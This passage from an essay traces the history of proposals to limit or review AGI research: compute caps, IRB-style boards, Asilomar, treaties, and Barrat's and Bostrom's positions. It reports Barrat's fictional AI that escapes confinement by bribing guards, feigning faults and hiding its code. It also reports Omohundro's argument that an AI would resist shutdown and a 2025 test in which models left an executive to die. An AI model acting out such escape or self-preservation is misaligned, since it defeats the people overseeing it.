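| Yudkowsky and Soares | One owner's unmonitored chips | 8 × 10^15 | 800 million |
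| Scher and colleagues | Chips outside monitored sites | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.6 billion |
| Aguirre | One AI system in operation | 10^20 | 10 trillion |

By Berglas's estimate, eight H100s have the computing power of more than 200 human brains. The newer proposals can allow that much computing power because they are based on the amount of computation present methods need to train a dangerous system, which is far more than Berglas thought a brain needed to run. Eight H100s working perfectly would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, while a computer at Berglas's limit would take three billion years.

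The newer limits also affect far fewer people. Berglas would have taken away everyone's computer, but Aguirre expects most buyers of ordinary computers to notice nothing, because AI chips are now very different from consumer ones. Branwen's political problem remains, and Scher and colleagues try to address it by having the United States and China lead the agreement together. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

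Better algorithms could still make any of these caps obsolete. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, a system that needs 10^27 operations today would need only 10^24 in about seven and a half years. Aguirre accepts that a cap might have to fall over time and might eventually become irrelevant.

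A cap as extreme as Berglas's would leave more room for such improvements. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research as well, because people could study existing language models and find methods that need too little hardware for monitors to notice. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on AI algorithms, and rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. Berglas had proposed limiting chips instead because he thought nobody could police research.

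## Proposals to review AGI research like experiments on human subjects

Universities already policed some kinds of research, despite Berglas's doubts. Since the 1970s, many American scientists have needed a committee's permission to experiment on people. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted similar committees to decide which AI projects could go ahead.

### How institutional review boards work

The American committees, known as institutional review boards or IRBs, owe their legal standing to the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see what the disease would do to them. It misled the men about the study and left them without penicillin long after other patients were getting it. The Associated Press exposed the study in July 1972, with help from a whistleblower. According to the Institute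 of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), an official panel then recommended that Congress establish a permanent regulator for, at a minimum, all federally supported research on human subjects.

Congress settled for a temporary commission, which the National Research Act of 1974 created to work out ethical principles, and left the reviewing to boards at the institutions that did the research. According to the CDC's history *Effects on Research*, studies run or funded by the federal health department have needed both informed consent and a board's review since then. In 1981 a presidential commission recommended that officials write common rules for the whole government within 180 days. They took nearly ten years, as the legal scholar Alexander Capron points out in a comment on The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*. Fifteen departments and agencies adopted the rules in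 1991, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017).

A researcher sends the board a plan that describes whom the study will recruit, what will happen to them and how they will give consent. The board has at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone from outside the institution. It checks that the risks are as low as the research allows, that the likely benefits justify them, and that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. The board can approve the plan, require changes or reject it. The current rules, reproduced in the US health department's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), also let it suspend or end a study that is already running.

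The boards have power mostly because an institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding. The rules don't cover research that the government neither funds nor conducts, though many universities apply them to it anyway. According to The Hastings Center, the United States had about 2,300 boards in 2023, and officials inspected only a small fraction of them each year. University boards have a conflict of interest because their universities want the grants, and commercial boards have one because researchers can take their business to a more lenient board. Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged that IRBs had critics and little formal power to enforce their decisions, but they thought the boards had still managed to regulate experiments.

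### Why Yampolskiy and Fox called some AGI research unethical

The proposal grew out of *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, a paper that Yampolskiy gave at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011. He argued that trying to give machines the ability to make ethical decisions was a mistake, and challenged scientists to build systems that could prove they were safe even while repeatedly improving themselves. He and Fox put a longer version online in 2012, which argues that research into AGI "without careful safety design in advance, is unethical".

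The main reason for such review is that AGI research endangers everyone. The law already restricts experiments that might harm the people who take part, and an AGI that competed with humanity for resources could kill people who had no part in the experiment. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live alongside very capable robots as long as the robots obeyed the law and respected property. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that people obey the law partly because they fear punishment and need one another's help, and that a machine much stronger than the state would have neither motive. It would have to want what was good for people from the start, so its builders would have to work out how to ensure that before they built it.

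The other reason for reviewing AGI research is that the machine might suffer. An AGI modelled on the human mind might be able to feel pain, and many experiments on it would then be wrong for the same reason that cruel experiments on people are wrong. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted engineers to avoid the problem by building machines that could not suffer.

Protecting people from a machine can conflict with protecting the machine from suffering. Copying the human brain might be a way to give a machine roughly human values, but it would also make the machine more likely to suffer. If it could suffer, isolating it to keep people safe might be cruel. A review board would have to weigh both dangers, and nobody knew how to test a machine for pain.

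The experts on the boards would need training in these new ethical questions. The boards would restrict projects that might lead to AGI by supervising them, limiting their funding or banning them. They would also encourage research on making AGI safe, provided that the research's own risks were in proportion to its benefits. They could require a project to confine its system, but Yampolskiy and Fox called confinement a stopgap, so it could not replace a safe design.

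Their standard for such a design required a safety mechanism to keep working after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. Ideally, each generation would also produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. They admitted that nobody could meet this standard. One obstacle was Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A machine might therefore be unable to prove that a successor which reasons in the same way is safe. A board that insisted on such proofs in 2012 would have had to reject every plan for a self-improving AGI, in effect imposing a moratorium until mathematicians made progress.

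On his own, Yampolskiy went further. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, called AGI research unethical without the qualification about safety design. He left out supervision and recommended that boards deny such projects funding or ban them completely or in part, with a possible exception for work on safety and control. The joint paper asks AGI researchers to prepare properly, whereas the essay asks most of them to stop. (Both quote the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski on dependence on machines, though the joint paper disputes his assumption that machines would want to dominate people.)

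### An imaginary project from 2012

Suppose a university team applies for a three-year grant in early 2012. In the first two years, the team will build a program that uses one method to learn to play fifty old video games from the picture on the screen. In the third year, the program will be able to rewrite that method and keep any change that raises its scores.

The board first has to classify the project. A program that played only chess would clearly be narrow AI. This one is harder to classify because the team wants it to master games that nobody prepared it for. One member points out that it still only plays video games. Another replies that the third year's work is a small version of the process that Good expected to cause an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy and Fox's criterion is whether a project *may* lead to AGI, so the board decides to restrict the project.

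Next, the board asks for the safety design. The team offers to run the program on computers with no network connection. The board makes this a condition, but when it asks what will keep the program's goals harmless after it has rewritten itself a thousand times, the team has no answer. The board members also discuss whether the program could suffer. They think it very unlikely, since nothing in the program imitates human feelings.

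The board approves the first two years under supervision. The team must report every six months and stop if the program begins to do well at tasks other than games. The board refuses to fund the third year as planned, but offers the same money for a mathematical study of how self-modifying programs keep or lose their goals.

This decision seems reasonable and places little burden on the team. But the team could leave the university and find an investor to fund the third year. DeepMind, a private company in London, was already trying to build AGI without oversight from any university board, and in December 2013 it presented a program that had learned to play seven Atari games from the screen.

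### The rules biologists made at Asilomar

Yampolskiy and Fox also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, a precedent closer to their main concern than IRBs were. The biologists who met there worried that genetically modified organisms might escape and harm people outside the laboratory. They agreed on containment standards, with stricter precautions for riskier work, and ruled out some experiments, such as cloning the DNA of dangerous pathogens. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that scientists had largely kept to these rules since, even though breaking them could have given a researcher an advantage over competitors.

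The biologists had several advantages that AI researchers lacked. They wrote the rules themselves, so most of the people affected already accepted the need for them. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that regulation may fail if developers consider it an annoyance and follow only the letter of the law. Most AI researchers in 2012 would have considered it an annoyance, since they thought AGI was remote. Biologists could also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and run small experiments to find out how dangerous the work was. It turned out to be safer than many had feared, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years. Compliance might have been worse if the rules had stayed strict for decades.

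The good record of genetic engineering since Asilomar is mainly that of scientists who worked in the open. The secret Soviet weapons programme used the technology to make germs more dangerous. Asilomar shows that researchers can restrain themselves when they believe in the danger, but their rules may not bind a government that wants a weapon.

### Posner's federal board and Wilson's treaty

Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge, had proposed a more powerful board in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he wanted a law requiring research projects in dangerous areas of science to go before a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board, which would forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Such a law could cover companies as well as universities, and a national board would be independent of the institutions whose work it judged. But Posner thought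 serious efforts to deal with AGI could wait while people gathered more information, so his board might not have acted on AI for years.

Neither kind of board could stop researchers in one country from carrying out a project that another country had forbidden. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty in 2013 to address this problem. Under it, experts would decide when a line of research had become worrying enough for states to restrict it. Wilson also wanted ethical oversight bodies for researchers, monitoring for the abuse of dangerous technologies, and some oversight of scientific publications.

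| Scheme | Who decides | What they judge | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRBs | A committee at a university or hospital, or a commercial board | Studies on people | Refusing or withdrawing approval |
| Yampolskiy and Fox | AI experts with training in ethics | Each AI research proposal | A complete ban |
| Posner | A federal board | Projects in dangerous areas of science | Forbidding the project |
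| Wilson | An international body of experts, then each state | A whole line of research | A temporary prohibition |

Wilson's treaty would require the fewest decisions, because experts would judge a field once instead of reading every proposal. This would be an advantage because few people had the expertise. Staffing 2,300 IRBs with at least five members each takes at least 11,500 people. A workshop on measuring progress toward AGI, held a few years before Yampolskiy and Fox's paper, brought together a dozen experts. A single national board might have found enough qualified members, but separate boards at every university would not have.

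### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Medical review depends on consent, but people can't refuse exposure to a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse to join a drug trial. In one respect this strengthens Yampolskiy and Fox's case, because researchers should not risk people's lives without asking them. But a review board can't ask everyone on Earth, so it would have to accept or reject the risk on their behalf.

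A review board would find it hard to weigh the risks of AGI research against its benefits. Suppose it put the chance that a project would kill everyone at one in a million. With seven billion people alive in 2012, that is 7,000 deaths on average, and no IRB would approve a drug trial expected to kill 7,000 volunteers. But about 150,000 people die every day, so a project that brought forward cures for most diseases by a single day could save far more than 7,000 lives. The decision would depend on probabilities that nobody in 2012 could estimate even roughly.

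Governments accept risks on other people's behalf, for instance when they license a dam or a nuclear power station, but the officials who decide are at least indirectly answerable to voters. That accountability is a reason to prefer Posner's federal board to a university committee, although a federal board would answer to only one country's voters.

IRBs are also poorly suited to reviewing AGI research because their job is to protect the people in a study. American rules forbid them to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the study discovers, so an IRB that followed those rules could not reject a project on the grounds that its results might help someone else build a dangerous AGI. The Hastings Center cites a study of 22 countries in which only the United States had such a prohibition, so a new law could easily leave it out. An AGI's escape during the experiment would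 be a direct effect of the research, but it would mostly harm people outside the study. The biosafety committees that American universities set up after Asilomar are a better model because they also protect people living nearby.

Private and military research is a more serious gap, because in 2012 a university board could not have stopped a company like DeepMind or a secret defence project. One reply is that drug companies also need a board's approval for their trials, under separate rules, and the US government will not let them sell a new drug without evidence from such trials. A government could restrict the sale of AI in the same way. This would not stop an army, which would not need to sell its AI, or a company that expected an AGI to make it too powerful for the government to punish.

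The boards would also have to recognise a project that might lead to AGI. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, asked how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. They thought narrow AI and AGI were really different, but they knew of no rigorous test for early steps toward AGI. The workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise such tests and reached no definite conclusion, and an earlier one funded by the US Navy had achieved even less. Goertzel and Pitt had a stake in the question because they were building an AGI system, OpenCog. OpenCog also illustrated their point, since some of its parts were useful as narrow AI.

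This is a strong objection to a law that tries to define AGI but a weaker one to a review board, because people set up boards partly to handle distinctions that are too hard to write into a law. The commission that Congress created in 1974 had to consider the similarly unclear boundary between medical research and ordinary treatment, and IRBs have worked with that uncertainty ever since. A board can look at a team's aims, methods and past work, and revise its judgment as the project develops.

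A review board will still make mistakes, and because AGI projects are rare, most of the projects it restricts could be harmless. Suppose a board reviews 10,000 AI proposals, ten of which could lead to AGI, and wrongly restricts 5% of the harmless ones. Even if it catches all ten dangerous projects, about 500 of the 510 it restricts, or 98%, will be harmless. This would be acceptable if most of them only had to send in a report every six months, but not if the board banned them. The range of measures in the joint paper is therefore more practical than the bans and funding refusals in Yampolskiy's essay.

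The board members' own beliefs would also affect the result. Typical AI experts of 2012 would probably have classified nearly everything as narrow. AGI researchers would have recognised more of the relevant projects, but they would have been judging their own field. A commenter on *Three new papers on AI risk*, the post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong, asked who would make sure that the regulators were trustworthy. The commenter also warned that holding back some researchers was a good way to let others reach the technology first. This warning applies to any country that acts alone, and Yampolskiy and Fox did not explain how their boards would become international.

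Timing was a further difficulty. Goertzel and Pitt expected little support for restrictions before an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that AGI was near. They thought AGI would then develop faster than diplomats could negotiate. The history of IRBs somewhat supports this view, because American agencies took almost a decade to agree on common rules after the public learned about Tuskegee. However, that delay is also an argument for setting up boards early, while they have little to forbid, because a government can give an existing board more power much faster than it can create one.

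### Review and approval since 2019

Universities and conferences later tried milder forms of review. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, observed that people had called for review committees without seriously considering how to design them. Jordan's design drew on IRBs, biosafety committees and animal research committees. This combination fits Yampolskiy and Fox's two concerns, since biosafety committees protect bystanders and animal research committees protect subjects that may suffer but cannot consent.

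In 2020 Stanford University began requiring applicants to one of its AI grant programmes to describe their projects' risks to society, and how they would reduce them, before it released the money. In the same year NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. The Stanford scheme can change a project before it begins, but the conference receives only finished research. Neither scheme aimed to stop anyone from building AGI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

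US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in 2023 that would require companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body, which could audit them. In 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would forbid companies to release an advanced system unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy.

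Testing before release solves some of the problems with research boards. It covers private companies, and evaluators can test an existing model instead of guessing what a proposal might lead to. But the AGI that Yampolskiy and Fox feared might do damage during development, unlike a new drug, which cannot hurt the public while it stays in the laboratory. A company can also use a model in its own work for months before releasing it. A licensing body that audited companies during development might notice such a danger earlier, so the 2023 framework is closer to the supervision that Yampolskiy and Fox had in mind.

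Yampolskiy has since become more pessimistic. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argued that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He developed the argument in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, and has urged developers to build narrow tools instead of superintelligence. In 2012, he and Fox wanted to hold projects back until their designers could show that the projects were safe. If nobody can ever show this, a review board would have to reject every AGI project, which would amount to a permanent ban.

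A board could accept Yampolskiy's argument about control and still approve some projects if it believed the remaining risk was small, because IRBs regularly approve trials whose risks nobody fully controls. But Yampolskiy has put the chance that superintelligence would end in catastrophe above 99%, and a board that agreed with him could reject every proposal without reviewing it.

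## James Barrat and the popular warnings of 2012 to 2014

Yampolskiy and Fox wrote for other researchers. Two books published in 2012 and 2013 covered the same danger for general readers, and neither author asked for a ban. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, thought a treaty against AGI would fail. James Barrat, a documentary maker, urged people to prepare for AGI much more carefully and called for a halt only years later.

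### James Miller on secret projects and first strikes

Miller argued in *Singularity Rising* (2012) that a country could build AGI in secret, so a treaty would not stop the race. Each government would fear that a rival was cheating and would gain overwhelming power if it succeeded.

How much this weakens a treaty depends on how dangerous governments think AGI is. Suppose a government values the present state of the world at 100, a safe AGI of its own at 120, a safe AGI in its rival's hands at 20, and extinction at 0. If both countries build AGI, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the risk of extinction is the same as if only one built it. The table shows the average value of each choice to the government.

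| Risk of extinction if anyone builds AGI | The government's choice | Value if the rival keeps the treaty | Value if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Keep the treaty | 100 | 18 |
| 10% | Build AGI | 108 | 63 |
| 50% | Keep the treaty | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | Build AGI | 60 | 35 |

At a risk of 10%, the government does better by building AGI whatever its rival does. At 50%, it does better by keeping the treaty unless it thinks its rival is more than about 62% likely to cheat. So inspectors could keep a frightened government in the treaty even if they couldn't find every secret project, though a single project they missed might still kill everyone.

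Miller also thought that a country falling behind might attack its rival, perhaps with nuclear weapons, before the rival could finish. This is in some tension with his point about secrecy, because a country cannot attack a project it does not know about. But it might attack on suspicion alone, and so start a nuclear war over a project that did not exist. Inspections would make that mistake less likely, so the danger of a first strike is also a reason for a treaty.

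### How Barrat came to write about AI

In 2000 Barrat interviewed Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for a television film he was making about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kurzweil and Brooks were optimistic about intelligent machines, but Clarke was not, Barrat recalled in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, a Smithsonian magazine interview from when his book was new. Clarke thought humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, so a more intelligent machine would steer it instead. The conversation with Clarke completely changed Barrat's view of AI, according to Danaylov's *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (2013).

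When Barrat began his book in about 2009, he meant it partly as a celebration of the internet, which he thought of as a kind of giant brain. In a radio interview, WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), he described how his plan changed as he kept running into what he called the "five minute problem": an expert would lecture on AI for most of an hour and mention only in the last five minutes that it might destroy humanity.

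Barrat interviewed people who were building AGI, such as Ben Goertzel, and people who were worried about it, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. He told the columnist Matt Miller, who wrote about the book in The Washington Post, that nearly everyone knew about the danger but few worked on it (Miller (2013), in *Artificial intelligence*). Barrat blamed "normalcy bias", the assumption that something terrible will not happen because it has not happened before. But some senior people in AI told him they had houses to flee to.

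Barrat also corrected the usual picture of I. J. Good, who had introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion and written in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good later decided that superintelligence was the greatest threat to humanity. In an autobiographical note from 1998, he suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", but he thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Good had thus come to share Vinge's fear and his belief that nobody could stop it.

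### The Busy Child

Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, published in October 2013, opens with a story about an AI that its makers call the Busy Child. It runs on a supercomputer about twice as fast as a human brain and keeps rewriting its own program. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3% more intelligent. The makers have disconnected it from the internet as a precaution. After two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human.

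Barrat asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. To get out, they could offer the mice cheese, or protection from the cats, who are probably building their own superintelligence. The Busy Child could likewise promise its guards money, longer lives or victory over a rival country. It could pretend to have broken down, so that someone connects it to another computer to find the fault, or it could hide its code inside a gift of useful software. It escapes if the guards give in even once. It then hides copies of itself on other computers and may seize power and water supplies. Next it gets people to build self-copying nanomachines, which turn the matter of the Earth, including people, into things it can use.

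Barrat's account of the first two days assumes that every rewrite takes the same amount of time. At 3% a time, it takes about 234 rewrites to become a thousand times more intelligent, which allows about twelve minutes for each. If improvements became harder to find and each rewrite took 3% longer than the one before, the same growth would take about nine months. If each took 5% longer, it would take more than forty years.

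The investor Peter McCluskey (2014), in a review also headed *Our Final Invention*, thought the book's weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on AGI considered this too improbable to deserve much attention, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. McCluskey wanted to read more about an AGI that takes years to surpass people. People would then have time to notice the danger, but the AGI could still defeat them, so Barrat did not need such a short timetable to justify his warning.

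Barrat also makes an arithmetic error about the nanomachines. He writes that if each one copied itself in a minute and a half, there would be 68 billion of them after ten hours, but reaching that number takes 36 doublings, or 54 minutes at the rate he gives. In Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), the programmer John Walker noted other slips in the book, including "Newton's second law of thermodynamics", but found nothing that invalidated the argument, and the arithmetic error does not invalidate it either.

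### The argument from basic drives

Barrat took the Busy Child's motives from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a sufficiently capable machine would develop the same few drives almost regardless of its goal. A machine cannot reach its goal once someone switches it off, so it will try to stay on. Energy, money and computers help with nearly any goal, so it will try to get more of them. It will also try to become more efficient and more inventive.

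Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, suspected that this was the flaw in Barrat's argument. In an October 2013 article for The New Yorker, he pointed out that Deep Blue played superb chess without showing "the slightest interest in acquiring resources".

Deep Blue is a poor counterexample because it could only choose chess moves. A program with no concept of electricity or money can't plan to get more of them. Omohundro's claim is about machines intelligent enough to understand that the world outside the game affects their chances of winning. Marcus partly accepted this, writing that machines' goals might change as they got smarter, and that nobody could simply dismiss the risk of a battle over resources once machines could reprogram themselves.

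A better objection is that the builders might give the machine a goal that restrains these drives. McCluskey could imagine an AGI either following its instructions literally or working out what its makers had meant. An AGI told to output moves that lead to checkmate might turn the planet into a chess computer. One that had to satisfy a human arbiter probably would not. "Human arbiter" is hard to define in ordinary software, but an AGI clever enough to take over the world might well understand the idea. McCluskey also complained that Barrat treated critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly and showed little curiosity about why experts disagreed.

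Barrat told his readers that extinction was the likely result of building superintelligent machines unless they began preparing "very, very carefully now". He could have argued for caution with the weaker claim that nobody knows whether such a machine would be safe. That uncertainty is enough reason to be careful before building one, but it does not show that extinction is likely.

### Barrat's proposals in 2013

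Barrat did not conclude that work on AGI should stop, though two remarks in his opening chapter sound like arguments for a moratorium. He writes that a handful of people should never be in a position to decide whether a great many others die, and that people considering whether to develop superintelligence should first settle how it will be disposed toward humans. Following the second remark strictly would mean stopping work on AGI until someone solved that problem. He mentions a treaty against superintelligence only in passing, to say that people would have little bargaining power against the machine even if their country and its rival had already signed one.

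The rest of the book is no stricter, according to *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, Ronald Bailey's review in Reason. Barrat discusses isolating the machine, making the first AGI friendly, and merging people with machines. He also considers components that expire unless somebody renews them, and Omohundro's plan to build AI in stages, proving each stage safe before using it to help design the next. He rejects Bill Joy's proposal of relinquishment as infeasible, and Bailey found "no grand proposals for regulating or banning" AI at the end of the book.

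Barrat was more specific in the interview with Smithsonian magazine. He wanted a science for understanding superintelligent machines before anyone had to live with them. He asked for an AI conference like the biologists' conference at Asilomar, and for a partnership between governments and companies, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which AI developers would share ideas about security. He mentioned that the biologists had suspended their research before they met, but he did not ask AI researchers to do the same. He also did not say that the partnership should be able to refuse anyone permission to build an AGI.

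In 2013 Barrat urged caution. He objected to the "unregulated development" of superintelligent machines but did not say what the regulations should forbid, and he relied on public opinion to produce them. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he still hoped that informed citizens would press companies to develop AI safely and "vote for measures that promote AI stewardship".

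AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2009 and saw no urgent need for action. In January 2017 a larger and more worried group met there, at something like the conference Barrat had wanted, and agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI. The principles were voluntary, and no laboratory stopped its research because of them. Barrat had foreseen the difficulty. He had told Smithsonian magazine that a "huge economic wind" was driving the technology, that Google and IBM would not want to share their secrets, and that the US Defense Department would not want to open its laboratories to China.

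### What reviewers wanted done about the danger

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, reviewed Barrat's *Our Final Invention* for Scientific American and thought it was weak on solutions, with only about half a chapter on what anyone could do. He was also less sure than Barrat that AI would transform the world. The AGI researchers he had surveyed in 2009 were divided on what would happen and when. But he thought an AI catastrophe was much more probable than a major asteroid impact, a risk NASA already took seriously.

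Baum listed two ways to avoid the danger, which were to design safe AI or to refrain from designing dangerous AI. He expected dangerous AI to be easier to build and therefore likely to come first, which made the second option more urgent. He thought people could be prevented from building it because human extinction is in nobody's interest, though someone would have to redirect the economic and military pressures that Barrat described. He suggested that a ban on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, might be a good start. An exchange could enforce this ban fairly easily, but the ban would remove only one of many commercial reasons to develop AI.

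Baum disclosed that he knew Barrat and was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. His review is therefore evidence that at least one person close to the risk community was willing to argue publicly for prevention.

Other reviewers accepted the danger but rejected a ban. Marcus thought Barrat had made a strong case for being "at least a little worried". He expected human-level AI to take at least twice as long as the two decades or less that Kurzweil predicted, but he didn't think the delay would matter much in the long run. He dismissed a ban in two sentences, quoting Vinge on competition, and then discussed how people might give machines good values.

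Bailey, who had attacked McKibben's *Enough* in the same magazine, called Barrat's book "terrific" and agreed that a superintelligence would talk its way out of confinement. He also agreed with Barrat about relinquishment and, like Kurzweil, thought a ban would drive the research underground. Walker, like Vinge, thought competition would keep the research going, even among people who worried about losing control.

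Matt Miller made a much milder proposal, that President Obama use his State of the Union address in January 2014 to announce a commission on the promise and perils of AI. Obama did not take up the idea.

MIRI's leaders were the most enthusiastic about Barrat's book. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, called it the best yet written on the most important problem of the century. Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute, compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. But unlike Carson, who had described particular chemicals that a government could ban, such as DDT, Barrat gave his readers nothing so definite to campaign against.

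MIRI could welcome Barrat's book without changing its strategy. McCluskey described the book as Yudkowsky's ideas in a slightly more organised but less rigorous form, so MIRI gained a readable account of its own case, written by an outsider. Barrat also praised MIRI's work on friendly AI and referred readers to the institute for more information.

No other popular book of 2013 seems to have urged a halt to AGI research. In his short book *Smarter Than Us*, which MIRI published in 2014, Stuart Armstrong called for more work on making AI safe. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later that year and an open letter in January 2015 reached many more scientists than Barrat had.

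### Barrat's predictions and his call for a halt

Barrat published a second book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion*, in September 2025. In it, he writes that he does not "think we're going to make it". Publishers Weekly, in a short review, found few alternative perspectives in the book and concluded that it "frightens more than it convinces".

By then several of his expectations had come true. In 2013 he told Smithsonian magazine that his contribution was to predict accidents and criminal uses of AI on the way to AGI. *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, Barrat's summary of the new book, lists forged videos, invented research papers and mass surveillance among the problems that have since appeared. He had also predicted that machines would become expert at programming, and AI now does most of the coding at leading laboratories.

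Barrat's forecast that computers might rival human intelligence in "as little as a decade" was somewhat early. A few companies now have systems that surpass most people at much intellectual work, but he said in May 2026 that nobody had yet created AGI. He also admitted to WXXI that he had expected the National Security Agency or another part of government to build it before private companies did. He was a little hard on himself, because in 2013 he had named Google and IBM among the leading contenders and called profit the main motive.

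Barrat thinks experiments have confirmed the argument from basic drives. He told WXXI about an AI that tried to suffocate a man who was planning to unplug it. He seems to mean a simulation that Anthropic published in 2025, in which AI models cancelled an emergency alert and left a fictional executive to die. The researchers had contrived the situation to see whether a model would do this. The result is disturbing, and it is evidence against Marcus's remark that chess computers showed no such interests. But it does not show that nearly every goal leads to self-preservation, since the models may have been imitating characters in the stories they learned from. Barrat also said that Omohundro had proved his claim mathematically, but Omohundro's argument was an informal one based on economic theory.

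In his summary of the second book, Barrat asks for strong oversight, regulation and transparency, which is little more than he wanted in 2013. He went much further in the WXXI interview. When the host asked whether people should simply unplug AI, he said yes. He would take it away from children, from sensitive infrastructure and from the internet, and would fund a safety research project on the scale of Los Alamos. He also wanted to "stop everything" until there was an international inspectorate for AI.

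This is a call for a moratorium, although Barrat did not make clear when it should end. At one point he wanted development to stop until people understood how the systems worked, which could take far longer than setting up an inspectorate. He again used the IAEA as his model and said that nobody could build a nuclear power station without its approval. But national regulators license power stations. The agency's inspectors mainly check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, so he would need a more powerful body than the IAEA.

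Barrat seems to have changed his position because he lost faith in the alternatives. In 2013 he had hoped that MIRI and others would find a way to make AI friendly, but in 2026 he said MIRI had worked on the problem for twenty years without making progress. He had also expected the public to have forced politicians to act by then.

A listener objected that China and Russia would keep developing AGI, and that intelligence services would continue even if every country signed a treaty. James Miller had made a similar point in 2012, and Barrat had once considered relinquishment infeasible. Barrat answered that China also wants to survive, and that the two governments will cooperate once they are frightened enough. That is plausible if both come to believe the risk is very large. Barrat thought it might take a "chastening accident" to convince them, but he feared that the first serious accident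 with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

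## Why the risk community did not take up restriction, 2000 to 2015

James Barrat referred worried readers to MIRI in 2013, but neither MIRI nor the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was asking anyone to stop building AGI. Researchers at both had published their reasons, mostly arguing that a halt could not work. Others have since suggested motives that the researchers stressed less, such as the hope of building a benevolent superintelligence themselves or the wish to stay on good terms with AI researchers. The stated reasons are easy to document, but most evidence about the motives comes from later memories and inference.

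### Bostrom on the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom gave one of the earliest reasons in his 2002 article *Existential Risks*. He argued that in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, nobody could fully enforce a ban on a commercially valuable technology. A partly effective ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation of a ban on self-copying nanomachines could be fatal.

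Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrived and in what order. He called doing so differential technological development. In the definition that Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, it means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For instance, vaccines should be developed before engineered germs.

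This policy could have led to a campaign to slow AGI. But in 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help them survive other dangers, such as nanotechnology. His argument gives too little weight to the possibility that people who face the danger later will know more about controlling a superintelligence.

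In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a fifty-year moratorium on AGI would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.000005 percentage points. The losses caused by delay were not Bostrom's reason for rejecting it, and Max More's objection that delay causes deaths carries little weight on this view. Anyone who accepted the calculation could reject a moratorium only because it would fail or make the danger worse.

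It was also hard to agree on what to slow down. Yudkowsky thought work on AGI was dangerous until someone had worked out how to make it safe. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to invest in AGI early, while computers were still weak and progress would be gradual. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported both arguments without choosing between them.

### Yudkowsky on strategies that need everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate, in a chapter he drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). One group with enough talent and money can carry out a "local" strategy. A "majoritarian" strategy needs most of a large population, such as most voters or most countries. A "unanimous" strategy fails if anyone refuses. He considered speeding up a good technology a local task and slowing down a bad one a difficult majoritarian task. Halting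 a technology, he wrote, tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy".

If 100 projects could build an AGI, and each independently had a 99% chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all of them would obey would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise it to 90%, each project would need about a 99.9% chance of obeying.

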